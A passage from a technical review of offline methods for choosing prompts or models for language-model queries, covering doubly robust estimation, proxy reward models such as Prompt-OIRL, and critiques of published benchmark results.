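When the proxy and the estimated choice probabilities are both somewhat wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the proxy overestimates A by 10 points on hard queries, and we estimate that people chose A on 20% of them when the true figure is 10%. The direct method is then 5 points too high, weighting is 10 points too low, and the doubly robust estimate is 2.5 points too high. But if our estimate of a choice probability were a fifth of the true value, $\delta$ would be −4, and the doubly robust estimate would be four times as far off as the proxy alone.

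Weighted estimates are also noisy. In the invented log, ten records represent all 100 hard queries, so the 95% confidence interval for A's average is about ±16 points, while A and B differ by only 7.5 points. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that how the logging system chose its actions greatly affects bias and variance in finite samples.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators by using them to estimate a classifier's error rate on nine standard classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a log by revealing the outcome for one random label per example. The direct method, with a linear model as the proxy, was off by 6 to 28 percentage points on average, while plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were off by less than one point. The doubly robust estimator also had a smaller typical error than the direct method on all nine datasets. On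 the two smallest, with 214 and 336 examples, the direct method beat plain weighting because noise in the weighted estimates added more error than the proxy's bias did. The tests favoured weighting in one respect, since the experimenters knew the choice probabilities exactly.

Operators of a real system often don't know the probability with which it made each choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a 23-session pilot in which the researchers had to reconstruct these probabilities by fitting classifiers to the log. The average calibration error was 0.05 for the assistant's choice of style and 0.157 for its choice of tool. An error of 0.157 would matter much more for a probability of 0.1 than for one of 0.9. The simplest remedy is to save the probabilities when the system makes each choice.

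Other problems remain even when the probabilities are right:

- Weighting requires that every prompt the new rule might use had some chance of appearing in the log. A system that always used the same prompt for a given query reveals nothing about alternatives. For a newly written prompt, only the proxy's prediction is available.
- The recorded query must explain the choice. If users switched to prompt B whenever a problem looked difficult for reasons that its text doesn't show, the usual corrections fail. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that the standard estimators assume this doesn't happen.

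### How much does the correction help in practice?

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, studied the closely related problem of choosing which of 13 language models should answer a query. They had every model's score on every query, so they could simulate a log by keeping one score per query and compare methods trained on that log with a selection rule learned from the full records. When model cost was left out, the rule learned from the full records scored 86.0. Their best method scored 85.0 from the simulated log, while a baseline that didn't account for how the log was made scored 66.9.

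But most of this improvement didn't come from weighting. A plain direct method, with a separate predictor for each model, scored 83.3. Fitting the predictor to doubly robust estimates raised this only to 83.5, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The best method also trained the rule to minimise bad decisions instead of prediction errors, which probably accounts for most of the remaining gain. The simulated log also broke the method's assumption that choices depend only on the text of the query, because models that had scored well on a query were more likely to be chosen for it.

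With many prompts, pooling similar responses, as Kiyohara et al. do, can help more than weighting alone. In their synthetic tests with 1,000 prompts, the method did better with 500 records than its competitors did with 8,000. A 2025 version of the paper adds a test in which Mistral-7B, an open model, writes film descriptions for particular users, with a trained simulator standing in for the users. With 50,000 records and 1,000 candidate prompts, the method improved on using no prompt by about five times as much as the other methods did. It needs no new ratings, but it calls the language model during training to see what each prompt would produce.

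### Splitting the proxy into three parts

An average can be right even if the ranking of prompts on individual queries is wrong. To see why, we can split the success probability into an overall mean and three parts:

$$r(x, \pi) = m + a(x) + b(\pi) + c(x, \pi)$$

The query part $a(x)$ measures how easy the query is, averaged over prompts. The prompt part $b(\pi)$ measures how good the prompt is, averaged over queries. The interaction $c(x, \pi)$ is what remains, such as a prompt helping on hard queries and hurting on easy ones. Each part averages to zero, and we can split the proxy's predictions the same way.

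As with the logistic regression in the previous section, $m$ and $a(x)$ cancel when we compare prompts on the same query. The selected prompt can differ between queries only if the interaction is large enough to outweigh the difference in $b$ on at least some of them.

Consider two equally common queries and two prompts:

| | A, true | B, true | A, predicted | B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
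| Easy query | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Hard query | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

If we count a prediction above 0.5 as "yes", the proxy predicts success for both prompts on the easy query and failure for both on the hard one. These predictions are right 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 81.25%. No other yes-or-no predictions could do better, because each of these matches the more likely outcome.

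Yet the proxy ranks A first on both queries. Choosing by its scores gives an average success of $(0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575$, compared with 0.65 for always using B and 0.675 for the best choice on each query. The system therefore does worse with this proxy than with a fixed prompt, even though the proxy has the highest possible accuracy.

The three-part split shows where it went wrong:

| | True | Predicted |
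|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6125 | 0.6125 |
| Query part, easy | +0.3125 | +0.3125 |
| Prompt part, A | −0.0375 | +0.0175 |
| Interaction, A on easy | +0.0625 | −0.0025 |

(The parts for the hard query and for B have the opposite signs, and so does the interaction when only one of the two changes.) The proxy's mean and query part are exactly right, but its prompt part is higher for the wrong prompt and its interaction is almost zero. The query part accounts for about 95% of the variation in true success, so a proxy can predict success quite well and still be useless for choosing prompts.

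### Training on the part that matters

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, try to remove the query's influence before learning the effect of the prompt. One model estimates the average score for each type of query, and another estimates the prompt embedding that usually goes with it. They subtract these estimates from the actual score and embedding, then predict the remaining score from the remaining embedding, using weights that depend on the query. The fitted model estimates how much a prompt improves the score over a baseline prompt on a given query.

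They motivate the method with the problem in the invented log, but their own training data don't have it. For competition mathematics they ran all 201 prompts on all 185 queries, and they covered their other two tasks just as completely. As they acknowledge, the prompt with the largest gain over a baseline also has the highest success rate, so with perfect estimates, subtracting the baseline wouldn't change which prompt is chosen. Subtracting it may help when the estimates are imperfect, because differences in difficulty no longer dominate the loss. They report that on new queries and prompts, their estimates agree with the true ranking better than an ordinary predictor's.

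A study of a different selection problem also suggests that the training objective matters. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) trained a small linear scorer to choose among several programs that a language model had already written. Training it to make good selections worked better than training it to predict whether each program was correct. Unlike a proxy for prompts, their scorer requires running the model, because it reads the finished programs.

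### What to measure

Sun and colleagues evaluate their proxy's predictions by accuracy and by precision, which is the share of predicted successes that are real. Neither measures whether the proxy ranks a query's prompts correctly. The example suggests that other measures are also worth reporting, depending on how one plans to use the proxy.

In the example, the proxy is right 81.25% of the time, compared with 61.25% for always predicting success. A predictor that sees only the query, and predicts 0.925 for the easy one and 0.30 for the hard one, is also right 81.25% of the time. Its cross-entropy is slightly lower than the proxy's, at 0.439 compared with 0.442. (The true probabilities would give 0.424.) A proxy that predicts no better than a query-only predictor has probably learned nothing useful about prompts.

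*Calibration.* A proxy is calibrated if, among all the pairs for which it predicts 70%, about 70% succeed. This matters for deciding which answers need checking. The usual test groups similar predictions and compares their average with the actual success rate. Our proxy passes this test because its two high predictions and their true rates both average 0.925, and its two low predictions and their true rates both average 0.30. But testing each prompt separately shows that the proxy's average is 5.5 points too high for A and 5.5 points too low for B. These errors are also the direct method's biases for the rules "always use A" and "always use B".

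To test how well the proxy ranks prompts within a query, we take the queries where one prompt succeeded and another failed, and count how often the proxy scored the successful prompt higher. Guessing would get 50%. If the two outcomes on a query are independent, our proxy gets 37%, and the best possible ranking gets 72%. Comparisons should not be pooled across queries, because that can inflate the result. In the example, the proxy gets five of the six possible comparisons among the four pairs right, but four of the six are trivial because they compare an easy query with a hard one.

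*Regret.* This is the average success lost by following the proxy instead of choosing the best prompt every time:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\pi} r(x, \pi) - r(x, \hat{g}(x)) \right]$$

where $\hat{g}(x)$ is the prompt with the highest prediction. In the example it is 0.10, compared with 0.025 for always using B.

As with the oracle scores for GSM8K, the measured maximum includes lucky answers when each pair has only one rating, so regret looks larger than it is. The gain over the best single prompt avoids this problem, as long as we choose that prompt on other data. Here the gain is −7.5 points, and even perfect selection would gain only 2.5 points over always using B, so a test needs enough queries to detect small gains. With 1,319 queries, the size of the GSM8K test set, the 95% interval around a gain of 2.5 points would extend about 1.4 points either way.

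A proxy that fails at ranking can still save work in estimating averages. One way to do this is *prediction-powered inference*, which *OTROPE* (2026) describes in its review of earlier estimators. We average the proxy's predictions over a large set of $N$ queries, run the model on $n$ of them chosen at random, and add the average error found there:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{r}(x_i, \pi) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( r_j - \hat{r}(x_j, \pi) \right)$$

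Suppose we use the proxy from the example to estimate A's average over 10,000 queries, half of them easy, and run the model on 400 of the queries. The 95% interval is about ±3.3 points. Averaging 400 real answers without the proxy gives an interval of ±4.8 points, and we would need about 870 answers to narrow it to ±3.3. The proxy helps because it distinguishes easy queries from hard ones, although this doesn't help us choose between prompts.

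### Predicting reward from the query alone

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy that predicts how good a language model's response will be before the model writes it. Their proxy selects a model instead of a prompt, and they tested both how well it predicts and how well it selects.

The experiment used 1,000 queries each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered every query 32 times, for 640,000 responses in total. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each response. The 32 scores for each query and model were then averaged, which removes most of the random variation in a single score. For each language model, a linear predictor was fitted to predict this average from only a 1,024-number embedding of the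 query. Each predictor was trained on half of the queries and tested on the rest.

The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in average reward that the predictions explain, for each of three reward models. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value means they are worse. The ranges cover the five language models.

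| Reward model | All queries | Coding | Mathematics | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Rewards can be partly predicted from the query, but much less well within mathematics or instruction following than across all queries. Some of the overall predictability therefore comes from recognising the type of query. In these reward models, adding the same constant to every reward for a query leaves the preferences unchanged, so preference data can't determine that constant. If the constant can be predicted from the query, it raises $R^2$ without helping anyone choose between options for that query.

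Hasanaliyev and colleagues therefore also measured regret at different trade-offs between reward and compute. Sending each query to the model with the best predicted trade-off did better than using one model throughout or choosing at random. It also did better than a shuffled version of its own choices, which used each model as often as before but on different queries, so that gain must come from matching queries to models. With two of the three reward models, the method also beat a rule that knew each query's category and used the model with the best record in that category. With GRM-2B, that rule did slightly better at one of the trade-offs.

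Another test used MMLU-Pro, a collection of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. As in Prompt-OIRL, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The four models ranged from 7 to 235 billion parameters. The predictions did almost as well as the rule that had access to the categories, and better than the other baselines.

The same design could work for prompts, with one linear predictor for each. Each prompt would have its own weights on the query's embedding, so the ranking of prompts could change from query to query, which a single logistic regression on both embeddings doesn't allow. But the predictors couldn't score a prompt that has no ratings. Hasanaliyev and colleagues mention swapping system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chat model, as a possible application, but they did not test it. Choosing among prompts may be harder than choosing among models, because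 two wordings given to one model probably differ less in their effects than a small model and a large one.

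## Does choosing prompts with the proxy give better answers?

In tests on three language models from 2023, choosing a prompt for each question with the proxy gave more right answers than always using the best single prompt. The average gain was about five percentage points. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo, TigerBot-13B-Chat and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on held-out questions from GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS, which makes nine combinations of model and dataset. They compared four ways of choosing:

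- *Best single prompt.* The prompt with the highest success rate on the training questions answers every test question.
- *Model confidence.* The target model answers with every training prompt and rates its confidence in each answer, and the most confident answer wins.
- *Proxy, rated prompts.* The proxy scores the training prompts on each test question, and only the top-scoring prompt goes to the target model.
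- *Proxy, all prompts.* The proxy also considers held-out prompts for which it has no ratings. This is the full Prompt-OIRL method.

The table shows the average success rate over the nine combinations, in per cent. The columns give the number of prompts with ratings.

| Method | 1 prompt | 3 prompts | 5 prompts | 6 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 47.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Best single prompt | 47.5 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
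| Proxy, rated prompts | 47.5 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| Proxy, all prompts | 59.0 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.6 |

The paper's headline result is a relative gain of 24.3% with one training prompt and 8.8% with five. The first is a rise from 47.5% to 59.0%, or 11.5 points, and the second is a rise from 58.9% to 64.1%, or 5.2 points.

With all six prompts, the proxy gains 4.5 points by choosing among the rated prompts and another 0.7 by considering the unrated ones. Finding the best of the six and using it for every question is much simpler and gains more, adding 12 points to the 47.5% of questions that a randomly chosen prompt solves on average.

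The oracle from the first section, which picks a working prompt whenever at least one of the six works, would average 85.1%. The proxy therefore closes about 18% of the gap between the best single prompt and the oracle. Part of that gap is luck, so the proxy closes a larger share of the part that a chooser could close, but we can't tell from these data how much larger.

The gain is also uneven. For GPT-3.5-turbo on one of the datasets, choosing among the six rated prompts raised the success rate by 13.7 points, a third of the total gain across all nine combinations of model and dataset. The other eight gained 3.3 points on average. That same combination also accounts for two thirds of the small benefit from unrated prompts, which added about a quarter of a point in the other eight. Sun and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails when a weak model is given the hardest questions,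 which they attribute to inaccurate predictions.

The comparison with unrated prompts favours the proxy in one respect, because the best single prompt has to come from the original six. For three of the nine combinations, one of the ten main held-out prompts did better than any of the six. If we instead pick the best single prompt in hindsight from all sixteen, it averages 61.4%, and the full method's lead shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.2.

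Model confidence was a weak baseline, since it did worse than a fixed prompt. A more natural baseline would be to run all six prompts and take the most common answer. Sun and colleagues mention research on such voting but don't include it in the comparison. Voting would take six calls per question, but anyone able to make that many would want to know whether it beats the proxy.

### Cost and amount of data

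Asking the target model to check its own answers takes two calls for every prompt. With six prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, this self-checking cost about $0.0056 per question and the proxy cost about $0.0004. LLaMA-2 ran on a local graphics card, where self-checking took 70 seconds per question and the proxy took 5 seconds. With 110 prompts, self-checking took 21 minutes and the proxy still took 5 seconds.

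Using the proxy instead of self-checking saves enough to cover the $27 cost of rating GSM8K's training questions after about 5,200 questions. Using it instead of a fixed prompt never recovers that cost, because a fixed prompt also needs only one call per question, so the benefit there is more correct answers. The proxy itself costs very little to run. Sun and colleagues' estimate of that cost rises with the number of prompts only because it includes embedding the prompts again for every question. They note elsewhere that the embeddings can be stored and reused.

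Sun and colleagues also trained the proxy on smaller samples, using GPT-3.5-turbo, six prompts and a dataset the paper labels SVAMP. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 71.7% of the test questions with the best single prompt.

| Training questions | Proxy, rated prompts (%) | Proxy, all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| 7,500 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| 3,000 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| 1,500 | 78.2 | 82.7 |

When it chooses among rated prompts, the proxy keeps half of its 13-point lead with a tenth of the questions. Rating six prompts on 1,500 questions takes 9,000 answers, which cost a little over $5. The success rate was still rising at 15,000 questions, so the proxy had probably not reached its limit. However, these results are for the combination with the unusually large gain, and the other eight may need more data to show any gain.

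### A stronger model

Sun and colleagues expected the proxy to have more trouble with GPT-4, because most of its ratings are 1. On MAWPS, however, choosing among six rated prompts raised GPT-4's success rate from 93.0% to 97.6%. This 4.6-point gain is about the same as the average gain on the weaker models, and it cut GPT-4's errors by almost two thirds. Adding unrated prompts did not help. With four or more training prompts, the full method did very slightly worse than choosing among the rated prompts alone.

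This is the best result in the paper for anyone using a strong model, but it covers a single dataset of short word problems. It doesn't show that selection would remove a similar share of GPT-4's errors on harder questions.

### Simpler ways to choose

A reviewer of the paper suggested doing without a trained proxy. For each new question, one finds the training question with the most similar embedding and uses a prompt that worked on it. Sun and colleagues tried this *nearest-neighbour* method, and also a proxy trained on pairs of prompts, for GPT-3.5-turbo on MAWPS. The success rates with six training prompts were:

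| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 71.8 |
| Proxy trained on pairs | 72.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.3 |
| Proxy, rated prompts | 85.5 |
| Proxy, all prompts | 89.4 |

When the nearest-neighbour lookup and Prompt-OIRL choose from the same six prompts, they differ by about three questions out of 1,685. With two, three or five prompts, the lookup is slightly ahead. Sun and colleagues conclude that the lookup falls short of Prompt-OIRL, which is true of the last row, where the proxy can choose from prompts that the lookup has no records for. The boosted trees therefore add nothing measurable here beyond the ability to score new prompts. The lookup has to keep all the training embeddings in memory, but they take up little space with a few thousand questions.

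The success of such a simple method suggests that many test questions are very similar to a training question. This would be unsurprising in collections of word problems, where problems often differ only in their names and numbers. A user's questions might not resemble any training question, in which case both methods could do much worse.

For each training question, Sun and colleagues paired a prompt that had worked with one that had failed, and trained the pairwise proxy to tell which was which. In principle, selection needs only this information, but the pairwise proxy did barely better than a fixed prompt. One reason may be that questions on which all six prompts succeed, or all six fail, produce no pairs and drop out of the training data. The pairwise proxy also has to process the question and two prompts at once, which makes the pattern harder to find. Sun and colleagues don't explain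 the result, and one result on one dataset isn't enough to reject pairwise training, especially as Li and colleagues found that training for selection beat training for prediction when choosing programs.

### The gain from a single training prompt

The 24.3% gain is hard to explain. Trees trained on a single prompt can't use the prompt's numbers, so they should give every candidate the same score on a given question. The choice then depends on how the program breaks ties, which the paper doesn't specify. If the program takes the first candidate or a random one, it isn't using the proxy to choose.

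The new candidate prompts could produce the whole gain without the proxy. If we pick the best of the ten main held-out prompts for each pair of model and dataset and use it on every question, the average success rate is 60.0%, slightly above Prompt-OIRL's 59.0%. The baseline is low because it averages over all six training prompts, including the bad ones, so a tie-breaking rule that happened to favour good held-out prompts would look like a large improvement. This would take some luck, since the 60.0% comes from picking the prompts in hindsight.

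But ties can't be the full explanation either. Sun and colleagues repeated the one-prompt experiment on the same MAWPS test questions with proxies trained on other datasets. The success rate was 76.4% with a proxy trained on MAWPS, 72.2% with SVAMP and 66.2% with GSM8K. If all candidates had tied, the training data could not have affected the choice, and the three rates would have been nearly identical. The program must have done something that isn't in the description.

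The proxy's input may have been an embedding of the whole prompted question, as in the paper's formula, rather than of the prompt alone, as in the paper's account of its data. The embedding would then vary between questions even when the prompt stayed the same, so the trees could split on its values. But they would still never have been trained on two prompts for the same question, so they might favour wordings that make a question's embedding resemble that of an easy question, even if those wordings don't improve the answers.

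The 24.3% is not good evidence that the proxy can evaluate prompts until someone checks in the code how the choice is made. The results for choosing among several rated prompts don't have this problem, because the proxy was trained on each of those prompts' successes and failures on thousands of questions.

### Tables that disagree

The baseline for the largest gain is also in doubt. In the comparison with nearest neighbours, GPT-3.5-turbo solves 71.8% of MAWPS with its best single prompt. A separate table of the best prompts for each dataset lists 85.5% for MAWPS and 71.8% for SVAMP. The proxy reached 85.5% on MAWPS when choosing among the same six prompts, so if the higher baseline were right, the proxy would have gained nothing.

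More likely, the two datasets' names were swapped in some of the tables. The experiment on smaller training sets is labelled SVAMP, but its results nearly match those labelled MAWPS in the nearest-neighbour comparison, with the same 89.4% for the full method and baselines of 71.7% and 71.8%. If so, the 13.7-point gain is real, but its dataset label may be wrong. A swap also wouldn't change the averages over all nine combinations. The best single prompts listed for the nine combinations average 59.5%, in line with the 59.4% in the main results.

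The entry for TigerBot on MAWPS can't be right under any labelling. It lists the best held-out prompt at 66.9% but the oracle, which picks the best held-out prompt for every question, at 64.2%. An oracle can't do worse than one of the prompts it chooses from. None of this overturns the main finding, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure for a single dataset.

### Training a model to write prompts

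Prompt-OIRL can only choose from a list. Two later methods write a new prompt for each query.

*QPO*, published in a journal in 2025, starts from the same kind of benchmark records as Prompt-OIRL. It uses them to train a small language model, which reads a query and writes a prompt for the larger target model:

1. Collect past queries and prompts with their ratings.
2. Train the small model by offline reinforcement learning to write prompts that earn high ratings.
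3. Have it write new prompts for the training queries.
4. Rate these prompts, add them to the records, and train again.

The new prompts should be better than the original ones, so each loop gives the small model better examples. Rating them normally requires running the target model, although far less often than in methods that search by trial and error. *QPO* suggests that when the target model can't be run, a reward model derived from the original records with inverse reinforcement learning could rate the new prompts instead. That would be a proxy like Prompt-OIRL's, but each loop would also train the small model on the proxy's mistakes.

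*TRPrompt* replaces the numerical rating with written feedback. With numerical ratings, two prompts that lead to wrong answers both get a 0, even if one was vague and the other misread the question. Written feedback can describe what was wrong with each. The method uses three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024. One writes the prompts, another answers the questions, and the third compares each answer with the correct one and comments on the prompt.

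Training runs for four rounds. In each, the prompt writer produces prompts for 800 training questions, and the commenting model reviews them. The prompt writer then learns to reproduce each prompt from the question and the comment it received, which teaches it what kinds of prompts go with good and bad comments. When used, it gets a new question and an ideal comment, and writes a prompt that would deserve that comment. In a separate search, GPT-4o-mini revises the ideal comment ten times per round to find the version that works best. Without this search, accuracy fell from round to round.

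The paper compares the method with QPO, Prompt-OIRL and the plain step-by-step sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, GSMHard (a harder variant of GSM8K) and MATH (competition problems).

| Method | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 85.6 | 28.0 | 39.4 |
| Prompt-OIRL, 6 prompts | 84.5 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| QPO, 1 starting prompt | 84.8 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
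| QPO, 500 starting prompts | 86.1 | 30.8 | 37.3 |
| TRPrompt | 84.5 | 31.8 | 41.4 |

On GSM8K, only one learned method beat the step-by-step sentence, by about six questions out of 1,319. TRPrompt leads on the other two datasets, but on GSMHard's 319 test questions it leads the step-by-step sentence by only 12 questions and QPO by three. On MATH, which has 3,369 questions, it leads the step-by-step sentence by two points, a gap close to what chance could produce.

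If Prompt-OIRL used the original study's six prompts, which include the step-by-step sentence, it would have nearly doubled its score on MATH by choosing that sentence every time. Proxies trained on GSM8K or GSMHard also did better on MATH than the one trained on MATH itself, which suggests that the training on MATH went wrong. These results come from a paper on a rival method, whose researchers had less reason to tune Prompt-OIRL than their own method. Still, they tested the proxy independently on a newer model and found no clear benefit on any of the three datasets.

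TRPrompt also needs much more computation. Training takes 48 to 72 hours on data-centre A100 graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes on a laptop for Prompt-OIRL. Each question then requires two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, one to write the prompt and one to answer. Some of the improvement may come from this extra computation rather than better wording. In the published example, the prompt-writing model's early prompts contained parts of the solution, but by the last round they were more general instructions.

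### How much does wording still matter?

Newer models have brought far larger gains than prompt selection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 85.6% of GSM8K with the step-by-step sentence alone, while LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model of about the same size, would have reached 58.2% even with the oracle.

For reasoning models, average differences between prompts have become small. Even the smallest model in Ku's law school tests varied by only 1.3 points across three prompts, whereas the best of Sun and colleagues' six prompts beat the average one by 12. The differences have probably shrunk because most of those six prompts are requests for worked steps, and a reasoning model works through the problem without being asked. A proxy for such a model would have to learn from some other difference between prompts.

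Wording still matters for evaluation and for particular applications. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) argue that testing all models with the same fixed prompt can mislead, because companies usually tune the prompt to each model before they use it. Manik and Wang similarly found that the prompting style changed which open model came first. Li (2025), in an online report on training models to reason, concludes that simple prompts are surprisingly good but don't work everywhere. These are reasons to find a good prompt for each model or task, but an ordinary search for the best single prompt can do that without a proxy.

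The argument for choosing a prompt for each query is that prompts can differ on single questions in ways that don't show up in their average scores. Meincke and colleagues measured gaps of over 60 points on single questions, but they tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Even if reasoning models still have such gaps, a proxy would have to predict them from the text of the question, and the results on 2023 models and Llama-3 don't show that it could.

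## Why does the proxy misjudge unseen queries and prompts?

A proxy can be wrong about a new query or a new prompt for at least four reasons:

- *The query is unlike the training queries.* For example, a proxy trained on one-step sums has to judge a question that takes four steps.
- *The prompt is unlike the training prompts.* If every training prompt asked for worked steps, the ratings contain no information about a prompt that asks for a one-word answer.
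- *The target model has changed.* Ratings of last year's model describe mistakes that this year's model may no longer make.
- *The proxy has learned which queries are hard instead of which prompts help.* It might predict failure on every long question, which is often right but doesn't help anyone choose a prompt.

Sun and colleagues report how often the proxy correctly predicts success or failure on new queries, both with its training prompts and with ten held-out prompts. These results are the most direct evidence of how serious the problems are, but the accuracy figures mean little unless compared with the accuracy of a constant guess, such as always predicting "wrong".

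### Accuracy compared with a constant guess

Let $b$ be the share of answers that are right, $s$ the share of pairs for which the proxy predicts "correct", and $p$ its precision, the share of those predictions that hold. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - b) + s(2p - 1)$$

The first term is the accuracy of always predicting "wrong". Each prediction of "correct" raises the accuracy if the answer is right and lowers it otherwise. So if fewer than half of those predictions are right, always predicting "wrong" would be more accurate.

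For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with five training prompts, the proxy's precision is 30.1% and its accuracy is 72.6%. The best of the six prompts solves 24.8% of the questions, so always predicting "wrong" would be at least 75.2% accurate.

For GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, the proxy probably predicted "correct" for nearly every query-prompt pair. Its accuracy is 65.6% and its precision is 65.7%. If a predictor always answers "correct", both measures equal the share of right answers. Both figures are also close to the 67.2% of questions that the best prompt solves.

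The table compares the proxy, trained on five prompts, with the better of the two constant guesses. All figures are percentages. Sun and colleagues don't publish scores for constant guesses, so we calculated ranges for most of them by applying the formula to the published accuracy and precision of the proxy and the self-checking model. The ranges are approximate because the published figures are averages over different sets of training prompts.

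| Target model and dataset | Constant guess, training prompts | Proxy, training prompts | Constant guess, new prompts | Proxy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MAWPS | 66 | 96.0 | up to 66 | 80.3 |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | up to 81 | 96.2 | up to 80 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | up to 66 | 65.6 | up to 65 | 64.8 |
| LLaMA-2, MAWPS | up to 60 | 79.5 | up to 57 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA-2, SVAMP | up to 59 | 80.0 | up to 57 | 65.5 |
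| LLaMA-2, GSM8K | 75 to 82 | 72.6 | 76 to 81 | 64.7 |
| TigerBot, MAWPS | 93 to 95 | 95.0 | at least 59 | 49.6 |
| TigerBot, SVAMP | 57 to 65 | 73.8 | 58 to 67 | 70.7 |
| TigerBot, GSM8K | 61 to 64 | 64.6 | 61 to 64 | 64.3 |

With familiar prompts, the proxy beats a constant guess on MAWPS and SVAMP by 15 to 30 points for GPT-3.5 and by about 20 for LLaMA-2. On GSM8K, the hardest of the three datasets, it is at best a few points better than a constant guess for any model.

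TigerBot's 95% accuracy on MAWPS is probably less impressive than it looks. The precision is only 59.3%, which is compatible with 95% accuracy only if about 7% or less of the answers were right. Always predicting "wrong" would then score at least 93%. But elsewhere in the paper, an oracle solves 92.9% of the same questions with the six prompts, which would require the prompts to succeed at least 15% of the time on average. At least one of the published figures is therefore wrong.

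A proxy with low accuracy can still be useful for ranking. LLaMA-2 answers between 18% and 25% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, so at a precision of 30.1%, the proxy's predicted successes are somewhat better than random picks. But the proxy is badly overconfident, because it gives each predicted success a probability above 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute the low precision to the shortage of right answers in the ratings. That shortage explains why successes are hard to find, but not why the proxy predicts so many that don't happen. Overfitting is a likely cause, because trees with up to ten levels of splits can isolate small groups of training rows in which right answers happen to cluster. Right answers are less common among new queries that fall into the same groups.

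### Queries unlike the training queries

In one GSM8K question, 30 bees leave a hive, half that number return, twice the original 30 leave, and then all the bees still outside come back. The question asks how many return at the end, and the answer is 75. GPT-3.5-turbo got this right with no prompt, but answered 45 with the step-by-step sentence, 90 with the APE instruction and 105 with the three-experts prompt.

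Suppose the proxy's training data had only one-step problems, such as thirty birds leaving a tree and half of them returning. That question and the beehive question share a topic and many words, so their embeddings may well be close. But the beehive question requires keeping a running total, which is where the prompted answers went wrong, and the proxy couldn't learn about that error from ratings on one-step problems.

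To test the effect of unfamiliar questions, Sun and colleagues trained proxies on each of the three datasets and used them all to choose prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo on MAWPS. The table gives the percentage success rate with six training prompts. The best single prompt is the one that did best on the proxy's own training dataset.

| Training dataset | Best single prompt | Proxy, rated prompts | Proxy, all prompts |
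|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 71.8 | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| SVAMP | 71.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

When the proxy chooses among the rated prompts for MAWPS queries, accuracy rises by 13.7 points if it was trained on MAWPS, 4.6 if trained on SVAMP and less than two if trained on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues attribute this order to the datasets' content, because GSM8K problems always need several steps of reasoning, while MAWPS and SVAMP are more alike. They also stress that the proxy beats the best single prompt in every row, but that comparison uses a prompt chosen on the wrong dataset. Rating the six prompts on MAWPS and keeping the best one would give 71.8%, slightly more than the GSM8K proxy achieves even with all the extra prompts to choose from.

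Training the proxy on a small set of matching questions worked better than training it on a larger set of similar ones. In the experiment on smaller training sets, which appears to use the same test questions despite its label, a proxy trained on 1,500 matching questions reached 78.2% with the rated prompts and 82.7% with all prompts. The SVAMP proxy, trained on several thousand questions, scored lower in both cases.

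The GSM8K row is limited evidence about unfamiliar questions, because that proxy was no better than a constant guess even on new GSM8K questions and so may have had nothing useful to transfer. The SVAMP proxy is clearer evidence, because it was 96% accurate on its own dataset but still lost most of its benefit on a similar one.

An accuracy of 96% is suspicious because it is hard to believe that GPT-3.5's mistakes can normally be predicted so reliably from the text of a question. SVAMP ("Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems") was published with 1,000 problems, but Sun and colleagues count 19,690 examples, so their version probably contains many near-copies. If near-copies of one problem fell into both the training and the test set, the proxy could score well by memorizing whether GPT-3.5 answered the other copy correctly. That would also explain why looking up the nearest training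 question worked as well as the trees. The test queries would then be unseen only in a narrow sense, and the results on GSM8K would be a better guide to truly new questions.

### Six training prompts are six points

GSM8K's 44,838 ratings cover thousands of queries but only six prompts, so the proxy has little data from which to learn how prompts differ. Each prompt is a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, and adding more queries only adds ratings at the same six points.

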